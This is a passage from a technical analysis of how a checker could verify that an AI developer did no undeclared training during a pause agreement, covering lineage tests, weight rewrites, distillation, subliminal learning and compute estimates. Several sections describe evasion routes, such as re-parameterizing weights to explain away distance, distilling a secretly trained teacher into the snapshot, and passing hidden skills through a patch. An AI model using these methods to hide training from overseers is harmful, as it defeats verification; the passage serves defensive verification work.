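Ogawa and colleagues tested a method for finding a model's parent on 25 trees of seven or nine language models. The method found the correct parent 74% of the time using the training examples, against about 17% for random guessing in the smaller trees. With other examples of the same tasks, it was right 56% of the time, and a simpler comparison of the models' outputs was right 51% of the time. A version that first estimated each model's set of tasks was right 84% of the time with the training examples and 50% with the other examples.

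Distance was much better at finding which models were linked when the weights were available. Ogawa and colleagues report that connecting models by weight distance recovered every link in every tree, but not the direction of each link. They gave their own method the root of each tree and a complete list of the tasks.

The method may be most useful to a checker for testing what a developer declared. If the developer says it made a safety patch, the checker could compare the probabilities that the snapshot and the later model assign to the patch's examples and to a range of other tasks, such as hacking exercises. A large increase on one of the other tasks would suggest undeclared training. The checker would have to think of the right task to include, as with the estimates of training data by Huang and colleagues.

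A rise in probability doesn't show how many updates caused it. Ogawa and colleagues trained every model in their main trees at the same learning rate for five passes through its data, so their experiments can't show whether a longer run would have produced a larger increase.

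## Rewriting the weights without changing the model's behaviour

A developer can use re-parameterization to change most of a model's weights without changing its behaviour. This needs no training data and little computing, yet it can move the weights as far from the snapshot as those of an unrelated model. A checker who treats distance as evidence of training has to rule out re-parameterization first.

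### A network with two neurons

Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, two hidden neurons and one output. The first neuron computes a + 2b and the second computes 3a − b. Each passes its result through ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is 2 times the first neuron plus 5 times the second. If a and b are both 1, the neurons give 3 and 2, and the output is 16.

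If we now swap the two neurons along with their output weights, the first neuron computes 3a − b, the second computes a + 2b, and the output is 5 · 2 + 2 · 3, which is still 16. The output is the same for every other input too, because the network adds the same two terms in a different order. But all six weights have changed, from 1, 2, 3, −1, 2, 5 to 3, −1, 1, 2, 5, 2. The squared differences add up to 44, so the distance between the old and new weights is about 6.6. The squares of the original weights also add up to 44, so the swap moved the weights as far as they originally were from zero.

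The step-length inequality gives a wrong answer here, because the optimizer produced none of this delta. Some weights moved by 3. At a learning rate of 10^-5, default Adam can move a weight by at most 7.27 times the learning rate per update, so the checker would conclude that at least 41,000 updates took place, when there were none.

The developer could also leave the neurons in place but multiply the first one's input weights by 10 and divide its output weight by 10. For the same input, that neuron now gives 30 instead of 3, and its output weight is 0.2 instead of 2, so it still contributes 6. This works because ReLU(10z) = 10 · ReLU(z) for any number z. The three weights have moved by 9, 18 and 1.8, a distance of about 20, and a larger factor would move them further.

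GELU, a smoother function that many language models use, doesn't have this property. GELU(1) is 0.84 and GELU(10) is almost exactly 10, so multiplying the input by 10 and dividing the output by 10 would turn 0.84 into 1.00 and change the model's outputs.

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^3498 equivalent reorderings of a small network with three layers of 512 neurons. The rank of the delta doesn't reveal a reordering either. If someone shuffles the 11,008 hidden neurons in one block of Llama 2 7B, the delta of the block's input matrix will almost certainly have the full rank of 4,096. The rank bound would then imply that the developer trained on at least 4,096 tokens, when it trained on none.

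### Which rewrites each component allows

In a language model, the feed-forward blocks work much like the small network above, but the attention and normalization layers have symmetries of their own.

| Rewrite | Outputs stay the same with | Outputs change with |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the hidden neurons of a feed-forward block | ReLU, GELU, SwiGLU | |
| Scaling a neuron's input weights up and its output weights down | ReLU, the ungated path of SwiGLU | GELU, the gate of SwiGLU |
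| Scaling queries up and keys down, or values up and attention outputs down | Standard attention | |
| Reordering the numbers that pass between blocks, throughout the model | LayerNorm, RMSNorm | |
| Flipping the signs of some of those numbers | RMSNorm | LayerNorm |
| Rotating the list of those numbers | RMSNorm without learned scales | Normalization with learned scales |

The rescaling rows mostly follow Kim (2026), *Same Function, Different Trajectory*. Attention multiplies queries by keys, so doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves every product unchanged. SwiGLU, which Llama models use, expands its input twice, passes one copy (the gate) through a smooth function and multiplies the result by the other copy. The smooth function makes the gate sensitive to scale. According to *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026), the rescaling symmetry therefore holds only for the other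 copy and the matrix that follows it.

The last three rows concern the residual stream, the list of d numbers that each block reads and adds to. Before a block reads the list, a normalization step rescales it. RMSNorm divides the list by its root-mean-square value, and LayerNorm first subtracts the average. *ARO* (2026) shows that RMSNorm on its own gives the same result whether a rotation comes before or after it, because rotating the list doesn't change its root-mean-square value. A developer could then rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix to match.

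In most models, however, the normalization step also multiplies each position by its own learned scale. Suppose there are two positions, with scales 1 and 2. Applying the scales leaves the list (1, 0) unchanged, but rotating it by 45 degrees, applying the scales and rotating it back gives (1.5, 0.5). Sweeney (2026) proves in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that only reorderings and sign flips remain possible when no two positions share the same scales in every normalization layer. He checked five public models and found no two positions that did. Rotation becomes possible again if someone folds the scales into the neighbouring matrices, so a pause agreement should require the later model to keep the snapshot's normalization layers.

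Some rewrites are innocent side effects of converting a model to another file format. Bin Adil and Aamir found that the usual converter to GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, reorders rows of the query and key matrices in Llama-type models. Their tool reverses this before comparing, because otherwise the conversion would make those matrices look unrelated to the originals.

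### How lineage methods cope with rewriting

Thakur and Khoury tested several lineage methods on models whose weights they had rewritten. Most of the tests used small networks of 16 blocks. They trained two originals and made 15 descendants of each. With 8 independently trained networks and 3 imitators per original, this gave 30 related and 22 unrelated pairs. They then reordered neurons, rescaled them, or did both, and confirmed that the outputs changed by no more than 10^-4. They also reordered the neurons in their small GPT-2 models, but couldn't rescale them because GPT-2 uses GELU.

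They compared their own score and weight cosine with three other methods. Aligned Frobenius distance pairs up whole blocks before measuring the ordinary distance, and singular-value distance compares only the singular values. Re-alignment, based on *Git Re-Basin*, first matches individual neurons and their scales. The table gives the AUROC for each method.

| Rewrite | Their score | Re-alignment | Aligned Frobenius distance | Singular-value distance | Weight cosine |
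|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.86 |
| Reordering, small GPT-2 models | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| Rescaling by factors of 0.5 to 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Rescaling by factors of 0.1 to 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Reordering and rescaling | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 |
| Reordering, rescaling, then fine-tuning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 |

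An AUROC of 0.0 means that every true descendant looked less similar to its original than every unrelated model did. Strong rescaling has this effect on a distance because it greatly increases the norm of the descendant's weights, while an unrelated model's weights keep their normal size. The singular-value distance still worked after reordering in the small networks, because singular values don't depend on the order of the rows, but it failed under any rescaling.

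The cosine results for rescaling look too good. Thakur and Khoury also report a margin, which is the average related score minus the average unrelated score, divided by the typical spread. For cosine, the margin was 76.3 both without any rewriting and after strong rescaling. If the neurons have similar lengths, factors between 0.1 and 10 should cut a descendant's cosine from nearly 1 to about 0.65, so the margin should have changed. The figures make sense if their cosine ignores each neuron's length, but a plain cosine would probably do worse than the table suggests.

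### Perfect ranking with almost no margin

Weight cosine still has an AUROC of 1.0 on the reordered GPT-2 models, but its margin fell from 30.7 to 0.8 and the scores fell by 97%. AUROC can stay at 1.0 despite these drops because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Suppose three unrelated pairs score 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and three related pairs score 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Every related pair ranks above every unrelated one, so the AUROC is 1.0, and the margin is 96. After reordering, the related pairs score 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06. The AUROC is still 1.0, but the margin falls to 3, and a checker who requires a score of at least 0.5 would reject all three related pairs.

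A checker in a pause has only one pair of models to judge and so can't rely on ranking. To tell whether a score of 0.04 means the models are related, the checker needs to know very precisely what scores unrelated models get.

Thakur and Khoury slightly overstate one of these collapses. They write that the margin of the aligned Frobenius distance fell from 72 to 3.9 on GPT-2, but 72 is the margin on the other set of networks. On GPT-2 the margin was already 3.9 before any reordering.

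The effect is much worse on full-sized models. For each of four public models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the researchers took a fine-tuned version, shuffled the hidden neurons in its feed-forward blocks, and compared it with its parent again. Cosine fell by 0.993 for Llama 2 Chat, 0.949 for Llama 3, 0.948 for Qwen2.5 and 0.934 for Mistral, a loss of more than 93% of the signal in every case. The researchers' own score changed by less than 10^-7.

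After the shuffle, Llama 2 Chat's cosine with its parent was at most 0.007, while OpenLLaMA, which is unrelated to Llama 2, scored 0.089. In this case, ranking the models by cosine would wrongly place OpenLLaMA closer to Llama 2 than Llama 2 Chat is.

For a developer that has promised to pause, rewriting the weights is more useful for explaining away evidence of training than for hiding it. If a checker finds a large distance between the snapshot and the later model, the developer could claim that its engineers had only reorganized the weights.

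### Quantities that rewriting leaves alone

One remedy is to compare only quantities that the rewrites can't change. In the two-neuron network, the product of the output weights and the input weights is 2 · (1, 2) + 5 · (3, −1) = (17, −1). Swapping the neurons changes only the order of the sum. Scaling the first neuron gives 0.2 · (10, 20), which equals 2 · (1, 2). Thakur and Khoury's score is built from such products, so its margin on the small networks stayed at 53.0 through every rewrite. After further fine-tuning, the margin was 49.1.

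*SELF* (2025) applies the same idea to attention, building its fingerprint from the singular values and eigenvalues of combinations of the query and key matrices. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool also uses singular values, and they treat low direct similarity combined with high invariant similarity as a warning sign in itself. They cite published attacks that defeated fingerprints once thought robust, so no single test should settle a dispute.

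These quantities can show that the later model descends from the snapshot, but they can't replace the distance. Adam's updates are limited in how far they can move each weight, but how far a product of two matrices moves when one of them changes also depends on the size of the other. The checker therefore can't divide the change in the product by the longest possible step to get a number of updates.

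### Re-alignment before measuring

Another remedy is to undo the rewrite and then measure. Ainsworth and colleagues look for the reordering π that brings one model closest to the other:

minimize ‖Θ_A − π(Θ_B)‖²

where Θ_A and Θ_B are all the weights of the two models. When only one layer's neurons can move, this is an assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs, and fast exact algorithms exist. With more layers, the order in one affects the match in the next, and Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the joint problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Their practical algorithm improves one layer at a time until nothing changes, usually within seconds to a few minutes.

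Neurons are easier to match in language models because the hidden neurons of a feed-forward block connect only to that block's own matrices. If the residual stream is in its original order, the checker can match each block's neurons separately and exactly.

An exact solution matters if the checker wants a valid lower bound. The true reordering is one of the candidates, so the smallest distance over all candidates can't exceed the distance that training produced. The resulting count of updates may be too low, but the matching can't make it too high. An approximate search may miss the best match and return a larger distance, which could lead the checker to accuse the developer of training that never happened.

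The search also has to cover the kinds of rewrite that were applied. Sweeney randomly reordered and flipped the signs of weights in models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Matching that ignored signs recovered only about half of the reordering, while matching that allowed for them recovered all of it. In another test, he rewrote Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned the copy for 50 steps on code and blended it with the original. Blending works badly if the two models' weights don't correspond. The extra loss was 6.14 without alignment, 7.69 with the true order but not the signs, and 0.00 with both.

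Rescaling has a neater solution, because Kim shows that each pair of matrices has exactly one rescaled version in which both have the same length. If the lengths are 8 and 2, the checker divides the first matrix by 2 and multiplies the second by 2, so both become 4. Doing this to the snapshot and the later model removes any difference in scale. It also removes some of the change made by real training, because ordinary training alters the relative lengths too. In Pythia 410M, the lengths of the query and key matrices drifted apart by a factor of up to about 6 in the deep layers.

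### Presenting the later model in the snapshot's coordinates

The simplest remedy is a rule, written into the agreement before the pause, that the developer must present the later model with the snapshot's order of neurons, signs and scales. This should be easy for an honest developer to follow. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, give a theoretical reason. Rotating or reordering the weights without changing the outputs also leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction. Under idealized training, a descendant therefore stays where its parent was along these directions. They note that Adam doesn't fully satisfy the assumptions, though their tests worked very well on models trained with it.

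Sweeney's measurements agree. He matched positions in the residual stream by how two models responded to the same texts. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its version trained further on mathematics, 96.2% of positions matched the same position in the other model. The figure was 100% for the pairs of base and instruction-tuned models he tested.

Zhang and Goldstein also use this to test for descent. They compute the rotation that best aligns the two models' token embeddings (the rows of weights for each word or word piece) and find the reordering P closest to it. If T measures how well the two agree, with a maximum of d, they estimate the chance of such a match between unrelated models as

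d! · exp(−T² / 2)

For d = 4,096, this is already negligible when T is 250, about 6% of the maximum. Unlike Thakur and Khoury's test, this test needs no comparison models, but it assumes that unrelated models have random orientations relative to each other, which is reasonable if they started from different random numbers.

If a developer has a practical reason to reorder the weights, it can give the checker the exact rewrite. For the feed-forward blocks of Llama 2 7B, this is a list of 11,008 positions for each of 32 blocks, or about 350,000 numbers. The checker reverses the rewrite and hashes the result. If nothing else changed, the hash must match the committed one, because reordering loses no information. Rescaling usually leaves small rounding errors, which change the hash, though scaling by powers of two normally doesn't. If a developer attributes a large distance to harmless reorganization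 but can't pass this test, the checker has no reason to accept the explanation.

Recording the rewrite is also more reliable than searching for it. Sweeney applied known rewrites at the start of fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B and compared the final models 1,500 steps later. Directly matching pairs of final models recovered 60.3% of the positions on average, with large differences between pairs, while the recorded rewrites were still correct for every position.

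### What re-alignment restores

After a successful re-alignment, the checker measures roughly the same distance as if the developer had not rewritten the weights. If the developer only reordered the neurons, the distance falls to zero and there are no longer grounds for the accusation.

The calculation is harder if the developer rescaled the model before training it. Suppose the developer made one matrix ten times larger and its partner ten times smaller. The larger matrix's gradients would become ten times smaller, but Adam's steps would stay about the same size, so each step would be ten times smaller relative to that matrix and ten times larger relative to its partner. Once the checker restores the original scale, a step of one learning rate in the partner looks like a step of ten learning rates. A lower bound based on the usual limit on step size could then be ten times too high. The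 agreement should therefore require the developer to train in the snapshot's coordinates as well as present the result in them.

Rescaling also changes the course of training. Kim trained a small language model for 10,000 steps, then rescaled a copy, which left its loss practically unchanged. After another 5,000 steps, the original had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 20.84 and the rescaled copy had 24.62. A checker who repeats a declared safety patch therefore has to start from the same weights as the developer, because an equivalent model could give a different result and make an honest declaration look false.

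Even if the developer did train in the snapshot's coordinates, the re-aligned distance does not determine how much training took place. The same distance could come from a few large updates or from many that mostly cancelled out, as it could if the weights had never been rewritten.

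## Distillation into new weights

A developer can also produce a model that behaves much like the snapshot without reusing its weights. In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. A checker can reverse a re-parameterization but not distillation, because the student's weights need not correspond to the teacher's.

### How a student learns from its teacher

The developer first chooses the student's starting weights, which can be random or copied from a trained model. It then runs text through the teacher and keeps the results as hard or soft labels. With hard labels, the student trains on text the teacher wrote, as if a person had written it. With soft labels, the student trains on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which contain much more information.

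Suppose that after "the cat sat on the", the teacher gives "mat" 60%, "sofa" 30% and "moon" 10%, while a half-trained student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. A common soft-label loss, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, multiplies each of the teacher's probabilities by the logarithm of its ratio to the student's, and adds up the results:

loss = 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.088

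The loss is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Its gradient for each of the student's raw token scores is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is −0.2 for "mat" and +0.1 for each of the others. The next update therefore raises the student's score for "mat" and lowers the other two. To compute that update, the training program backpropagates these three numbers through the student's own matrices, without using the teacher's weights.

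A student that starts from random weights ends up with those weights plus its own updates. Many different sets of weights can produce nearly the same outputs, and the training does not push the student towards the teacher's weights.

### Students with fresh weights

Thakur and Khoury trained the GPT-2 students in their lineage test with a loss that came half from ordinary training on children's stories and half from the teacher's probabilities, which they flattened by dividing the raw scores by 2. In the example above, this would turn 60%, 30% and 10% into about 47%, 33% and 19%, so the student would learn more from the less likely words. After two passes through the data, the students scored about 0.002 against their teachers, no higher than unrelated models.

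The students imitated their teachers, but this was hard to see in their outputs. A student's most likely next token matched its teacher's 79% of the time, only 1.4 percentage points more often than that of an independently trained model with similar training data. A checker therefore couldn't conclude much from a 79% match.

Distillation into fresh weights also removes the basis of the step-length inequality. If R is the student's random starting weights, then

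W1 − W0 = (R − W0) + s(1) + s(2) + … + s(N)

The inequality holds only if the first term is zero. Here that term is the gap between the snapshot and the student's random initial weights, which no update produced. If a typical weight in both models is about 0.02, the models differ by about 0.028 per weight. At a learning rate of 10^-4, a checker who divided this difference by Adam's limit of 1.16 learning rates per update would report at least 240 updates. That figure is unrelated to the student's training, which may have taken a million updates or may have ended before the pause began.

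The checker should therefore report that the weights give no bound, rather than a bound of zero. A fresh student needs an entire training run, and readers could take zero to mean that little training separates the two models. The developer could restore a lower bound by disclosing the random seed that generated R, since the checker could then measure how far the student moved from its real starting point. This still wouldn't show when the training took place.

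If the developer promised that any later model would descend from the snapshot, an "unrelated" verdict is a warning in itself, whatever the number of updates. The agreement should treat a failed comparison as a warning too, because developers often distill into a smaller model, which the lineage score can't compare with the snapshot.

The checker has to realign the two models' residual streams before treating the verdict as a violation. Unlike reordering neurons inside a block, reordering the positions in the stream changes the lineage score, so without realignment a real descendant could look unrelated.

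### Students that start from the snapshot

A developer that wants to hide training would do better to start the student from the snapshot. Suppose it copies the snapshot on the first day of the pause and secretly trains the copy for 50,000 updates. The trained copy, the teacher, generates answers to several thousand prompts. The developer then trains the original snapshot on these answers for 1,000 updates, presents the result as the later model and deletes the teacher.

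The delta then reflects only the student's 1,000 updates. Lineage tests correctly show that the later model descends from the snapshot, but no valid lower bound from the weights can exceed 1,000, even though the developer made 51,000 updates in total. If the developer presents the teacher's answers as the data for a safety patch, the checker can rerun the 1,000 updates and get the same weights without discovering the teacher. The checker would also have to ask which model wrote the answers, and verify the reply by regenerating some of the answers from a model whose hash predates the pause.

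A student model can gain a useful amount from little data, though it won't learn everything its teacher knows. *TextSeal* (2026), a paper on watermarking, describes training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, on a 14-billion-weight teacher's worked solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. The student's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose by 10% to 15%. The teacher was itself a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its much larger R1. Comparing the student before and after distillation would not reveal the training that went into the teacher or R1.

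### What distillation costs

In the secret-teacher example, nearly all the compute goes into the teacher, and little goes into passing on what it learned. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), another watermarking paper, describes one such transfer. The teacher continued 40,000 text openings by 512 tokens each, producing about 20 million tokens. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights then trained on this text for three passes, using LoRA.

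As a rule of thumb, running a model on one token takes two operations per weight, and training on that token takes six. This puts the student's training at roughly 3 × 10^18 FLOP, which a chip performing 10^15 operations per second could finish in under an hour at full speed. Generating the text would add about a ninth of that if the teacher were the same size as the student. The student was 2.4% to 3.1% less accurate than its teacher, and its perplexity was 18.5% to 21% worse. The compute ceiling in the earlier example, 10,000 chips running for two weeks, is about four million times the compute used to train the student.

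Some kinds of distillation need even less text. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) passed a teacher's preference for a particular animal to a small Pythia model. The student wrote text, and the teacher supplied its own probabilities for each token. A few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, had about 90% of the effect of 20,000. A skill such as hacking is much more complex than a preference and would probably take more text.

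A fresh student takes far more compute, because it has to learn language from nothing. Thakur and Khoury's original models made three training passes through the stories and their students made two, but each student pass also required running the teacher. If both used the same stories, training the original took the equivalent of 9 forward passes through the whole collection, and training the student took 8. Starting from fresh weights therefore saved almost no compute, and the developer would also have to explain an "unrelated" verdict.

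### Recognizing a student by its outputs

Since a fresh student's weights contain no trace of its teacher, the remaining evidence is in its behaviour. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether two models are related by looking for shared mistakes. It starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark. It keeps questions on which the source model prefers the same wrong answer by a clear margin in every option order, and which an unrelated model usually answers differently. The 40 best questions become the source's fingerprint. The suspect model answers each one with the options in four orders, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the source's mistakes.

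The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B matched the source on 39 of the 40 questions, while the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched it on 10. On 40 random questions, the counts were 32 and 21. Across 770 pairs built from 56 public models, the test had an AUROC of 0.967. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on at most 1% of unrelated pairs, it detected 86 of the 98 related pairs.

The benchmark includes distilled models but doesn't test whether Stemma can identify a teacher. Six of its seven model families contain a distilled model that started from the family's own base model and was trained on another model's outputs. Zhang and colleagues count two models as related if they belong to the same family. One distilled Mistral model, judging by its name, had a teacher built on Qwen, but they count it as related only to other Mistral models. If it had picked up Qwen's mistakes, a match with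 Qwen would have counted as a false alarm.

Zhang and colleagues give no separate score for the distilled models, none of which started from fresh weights. They also assume that nobody adapts the suspect model to evade the test, which a covert developer might do. Even a perfect version of the test wouldn't reveal the secret teacher, because a student that starts from the snapshot should match it.

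In *Poster*, a preliminary study, Chen and Du (2026) test for distillation by training two groups of comparison models, one on the teacher's written reasoning and the other only on reference answers. They measure how well a suspect model predicts the teacher's reasoning, then use the two groups to convert that measurement into a p-value. With a Qwen2.5-7B teacher and Llama-3.2-3B suspects, the test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02. A checker could use this method to see whether a student with new weights had learned from the snapshot. It can't detect distillation from a deleted teacher, because the checker needs the teacher's outputs.

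Simpler comparisons of behaviour are less reliable. Thakur and Khoury tested two older methods on benchmarks that count distilled students as unrelated. CKA, which compares the models' internal activations, had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.86. IPGuard, which compares answers to borderline inputs, had AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.91. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) also warns that tests based on output similarity are not always reliable.

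A watermark, a statistical pattern that the developer plants in a model's text, gives a stronger signal. In both *TextSeal* and *WoE Wrote It?*, students picked up the watermark from their teachers' text. In *WoE Wrote It?*, students of an unwatermarked teacher also set off the detector slightly more often than its 1% target, so a checker would need such students for comparison. A pause agreement could require a watermark on everything the snapshot writes, which would help identify fresh students trained on its outputs. But a developer with a secret teacher would leave the watermark out.

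### Subliminal learning as an ancestry test

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their main experiment, a teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls, mainly when it shared the teacher's base model.

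A checker could try to turn this into an ancestry test by instructing the snapshot to have a preference, having it write numbers, and training the later model on them. If the later model acquires the preference, the two may be related. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why this might work. It found that the instruction acts roughly like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and that the student learns to add a similar one. Different models represent the same concept differently, so a vector that means "owl" in one has little meaning in another.

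A student related to its teacher can pick up much more of the teacher's preferences than an unrelated student. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that teacher and student must have the same starting weights for a preference to transfer this way.

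Tang and colleagues show that this isn't strictly necessary. They used small Pythia models whose starting weights and order of training data they could vary separately, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers generated by an unbiased model. The table covers students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did.

| Shared by teacher and student | Share of runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (points) | Largest gain (points) |
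|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |

The typical gain is far larger when the student and teacher share a model, but one run with entirely different starting weights and data order gained 61.1 points, well above the same-model median. A single positive result therefore doesn't prove ancestry. Pairs that shared a model had no consistent advantage when students trained on the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers, so the checker would have to use hard labels.

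A negative result isn't conclusive either. Blank and colleagues found that four of the 16 animal preferences they tried didn't transfer even within one model. Tang and colleagues found that models early in pretraining transfer preferences weakly. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect disappears with full fine-tuning, though Tang and colleagues produced it with full fine-tuning in a small model. The checker runs the training and can choose LoRA, but would also have to show that the preference transfers from the snapshot to a copy of itself. If the checker has both sets of weights, the lineage score takes less compute and is more reliable.

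The test fails in both distillation cases anyway. A student trained from scratch would usually look unrelated to the snapshot, as it does when weights are compared. A student that started from the snapshot would pass no matter how long its secret teacher had trained.

For a pause, subliminal learning matters more as a way to hide training. The effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, as a secret teacher and its student would if both came from the snapshot. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that could count letters with 97.6% accuracy answered 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student with the same base model got better at counting letters by training on those answers, though it stayed far below the teacher. At the stated batch size, its training took only about 130 updates. A control student trained on the base model's answers remained at 26.6%, and a student built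 on a different model, Nemotron, gained almost nothing. A checker could therefore read every example in a declared safety patch and find no sign of the skill it passes on.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify traits that a student inherits from its teacher by comparing the student's LoRA update with directions that the base model associates with particular words. The method doesn't require the training data or the teacher, so a checker could try it on the difference between the snapshot and the later model. A match could reveal a topic that the developer hadn't declared, but not how many updates the teacher had made.

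## From a number of updates to an amount of compute

Even a checker who knew that exactly 10,000 updates separate the snapshot from the later model would have to convert those updates into compute. The weights hold almost no information about how much compute each update took.

### Six operations per weight per token

The rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each training token comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and computing the gradients takes about four operations more. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) extends this to a whole run. With P weights, b tokens per update and N updates:

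C ≈ 6 · P · b · N

P should include only the weights the model uses for a given token. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about 1.04 trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token, so counting all of them would overstate the compute by a factor of 32. The formula also leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. For a model 8,192 numbers wide, that part is about as large as everything else when the text is around 98,000 tokens long. With LoRA the factor is closer to four than six, because the program doesn't need gradients for the frozen weights.

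A checker who holds the weights knows P but not b. The table below gives results for a 70-billion-weight model that uses all its weights on every token. The last column assumes 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that speed.

| Tokens per update | Compute for 10,000 updates | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP | 11 seconds |
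| 1 million | 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 18 minutes |
| 10 million | 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 3 hours |

Batch sizes vary this way even within one project. Code Llama's instruction stage used about an eighth as many tokens per update as its main stage. A gradient averaged over 10 million tokens is only a little more accurate than one averaged over 1 million, so at some point larger batches stop being worth the money, but nobody can determine that point from the later model.

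Estimates stay rough even when a developer discloses a lot. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, prefers to count operations as above, according to its methods page, *Estimation*. If the details are missing, it multiplies chip time by the chip's peak speed and by utilization, the share of peak speed that a run achieves, which is typically 30% to 50% in large runs. OpenAI's ImageGPT took about 2,500 chip-days, which at 30% utilization comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI gives its best-documented estimates a 90% range of a factor of three in either direction, and its most speculative ones, such as GPT-4's, a factor of 31. With the narrower range, an estimate of 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP would run from 1.4 × 10^21 to 1.3 × 10^22, so it couldn't settle whether a developer had stayed under a limit of 5 × 10^21.

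### Reinforcement learning

RL makes the number of updates a worse guide to compute, because much of the arithmetic happens before each update. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divides the compute of an RL run into generating attempts, grading them with a second model if there is one, and updating the model, which is the only part that changes the weights.

Generating a token takes one forward pass, or two operations per weight, compared with six for training on it. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also uses the figure of two. If the developer trains once on every attempt, generation accounts for two operations in every eight, or 25%. If it generates 16 attempts at each task and trains only on the best one, generation accounts for 32 in every 38, or 84%. In the 70-billion-weight example with a million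 tokens per update, including the generation of all 16 attempts raises the total from 4.2 × 10^21 to 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and the delta contains no record of the 15 rejected attempts.

Wilhelm and Kao measured what share of a fixed compute budget should go to updates, using LoRA on small Qwen models that solved mathematics problems. For a model with 3 billion weights, the best share was about 72% when simple rules graded the answers and about 44% when a 7-billion-weight model graded them. Total compute could therefore be about 1.4 or 2.3 times the compute of the updates alone. These runs used two attempts per task and fairly short answers, so they probably understate the share of compute a frontier developer uses for generation.

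Generation takes a larger share of chip time than of FLOP, because chips generate text much less efficiently than they train on it. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for RL, though an appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1% to 10%. If generation ran at 5% of peak speed and updates at 25%, generation would take over 60% of the chip time in the simple case where it accounts for 25% of the FLOP.

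This affects how to read companies' claims about their own compute. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used ten times as much RL compute as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, reported that RL and pretraining got equal compute, a first in the industry. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. If "equal" refers to chip time, and pretraining ran at 30% to 50% utilization and RL at 5% to 20%, RL accounts for 9% to 40% of the operations.

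Cursor, a maker of coding tools, offers the clearest recent case because its starting point is public. It built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quoted a Cursor executive as saying that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from that base. Two months later Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi checkpoint, and Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) put Cursor's share of the compute at 85%. If both figures are right, Cursor used about three times Moonshot's compute on the first model and nearly six times on the second, which shows that a developer can use far more compute after a snapshot than before it. Outsiders can't check these figures, which include continued pretraining on code as well as RL.

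Theory doesn't help much in guessing the split. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted scaling laws to small models and found that RL should get a growing share as the total budget grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) gives pretraining the largest share and finds that the best RL share rises at first and then falls. A checker filling in a missing RL figure could defend either a share that keeps growing or one that eventually falls.

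### Spending that never reaches the final weights

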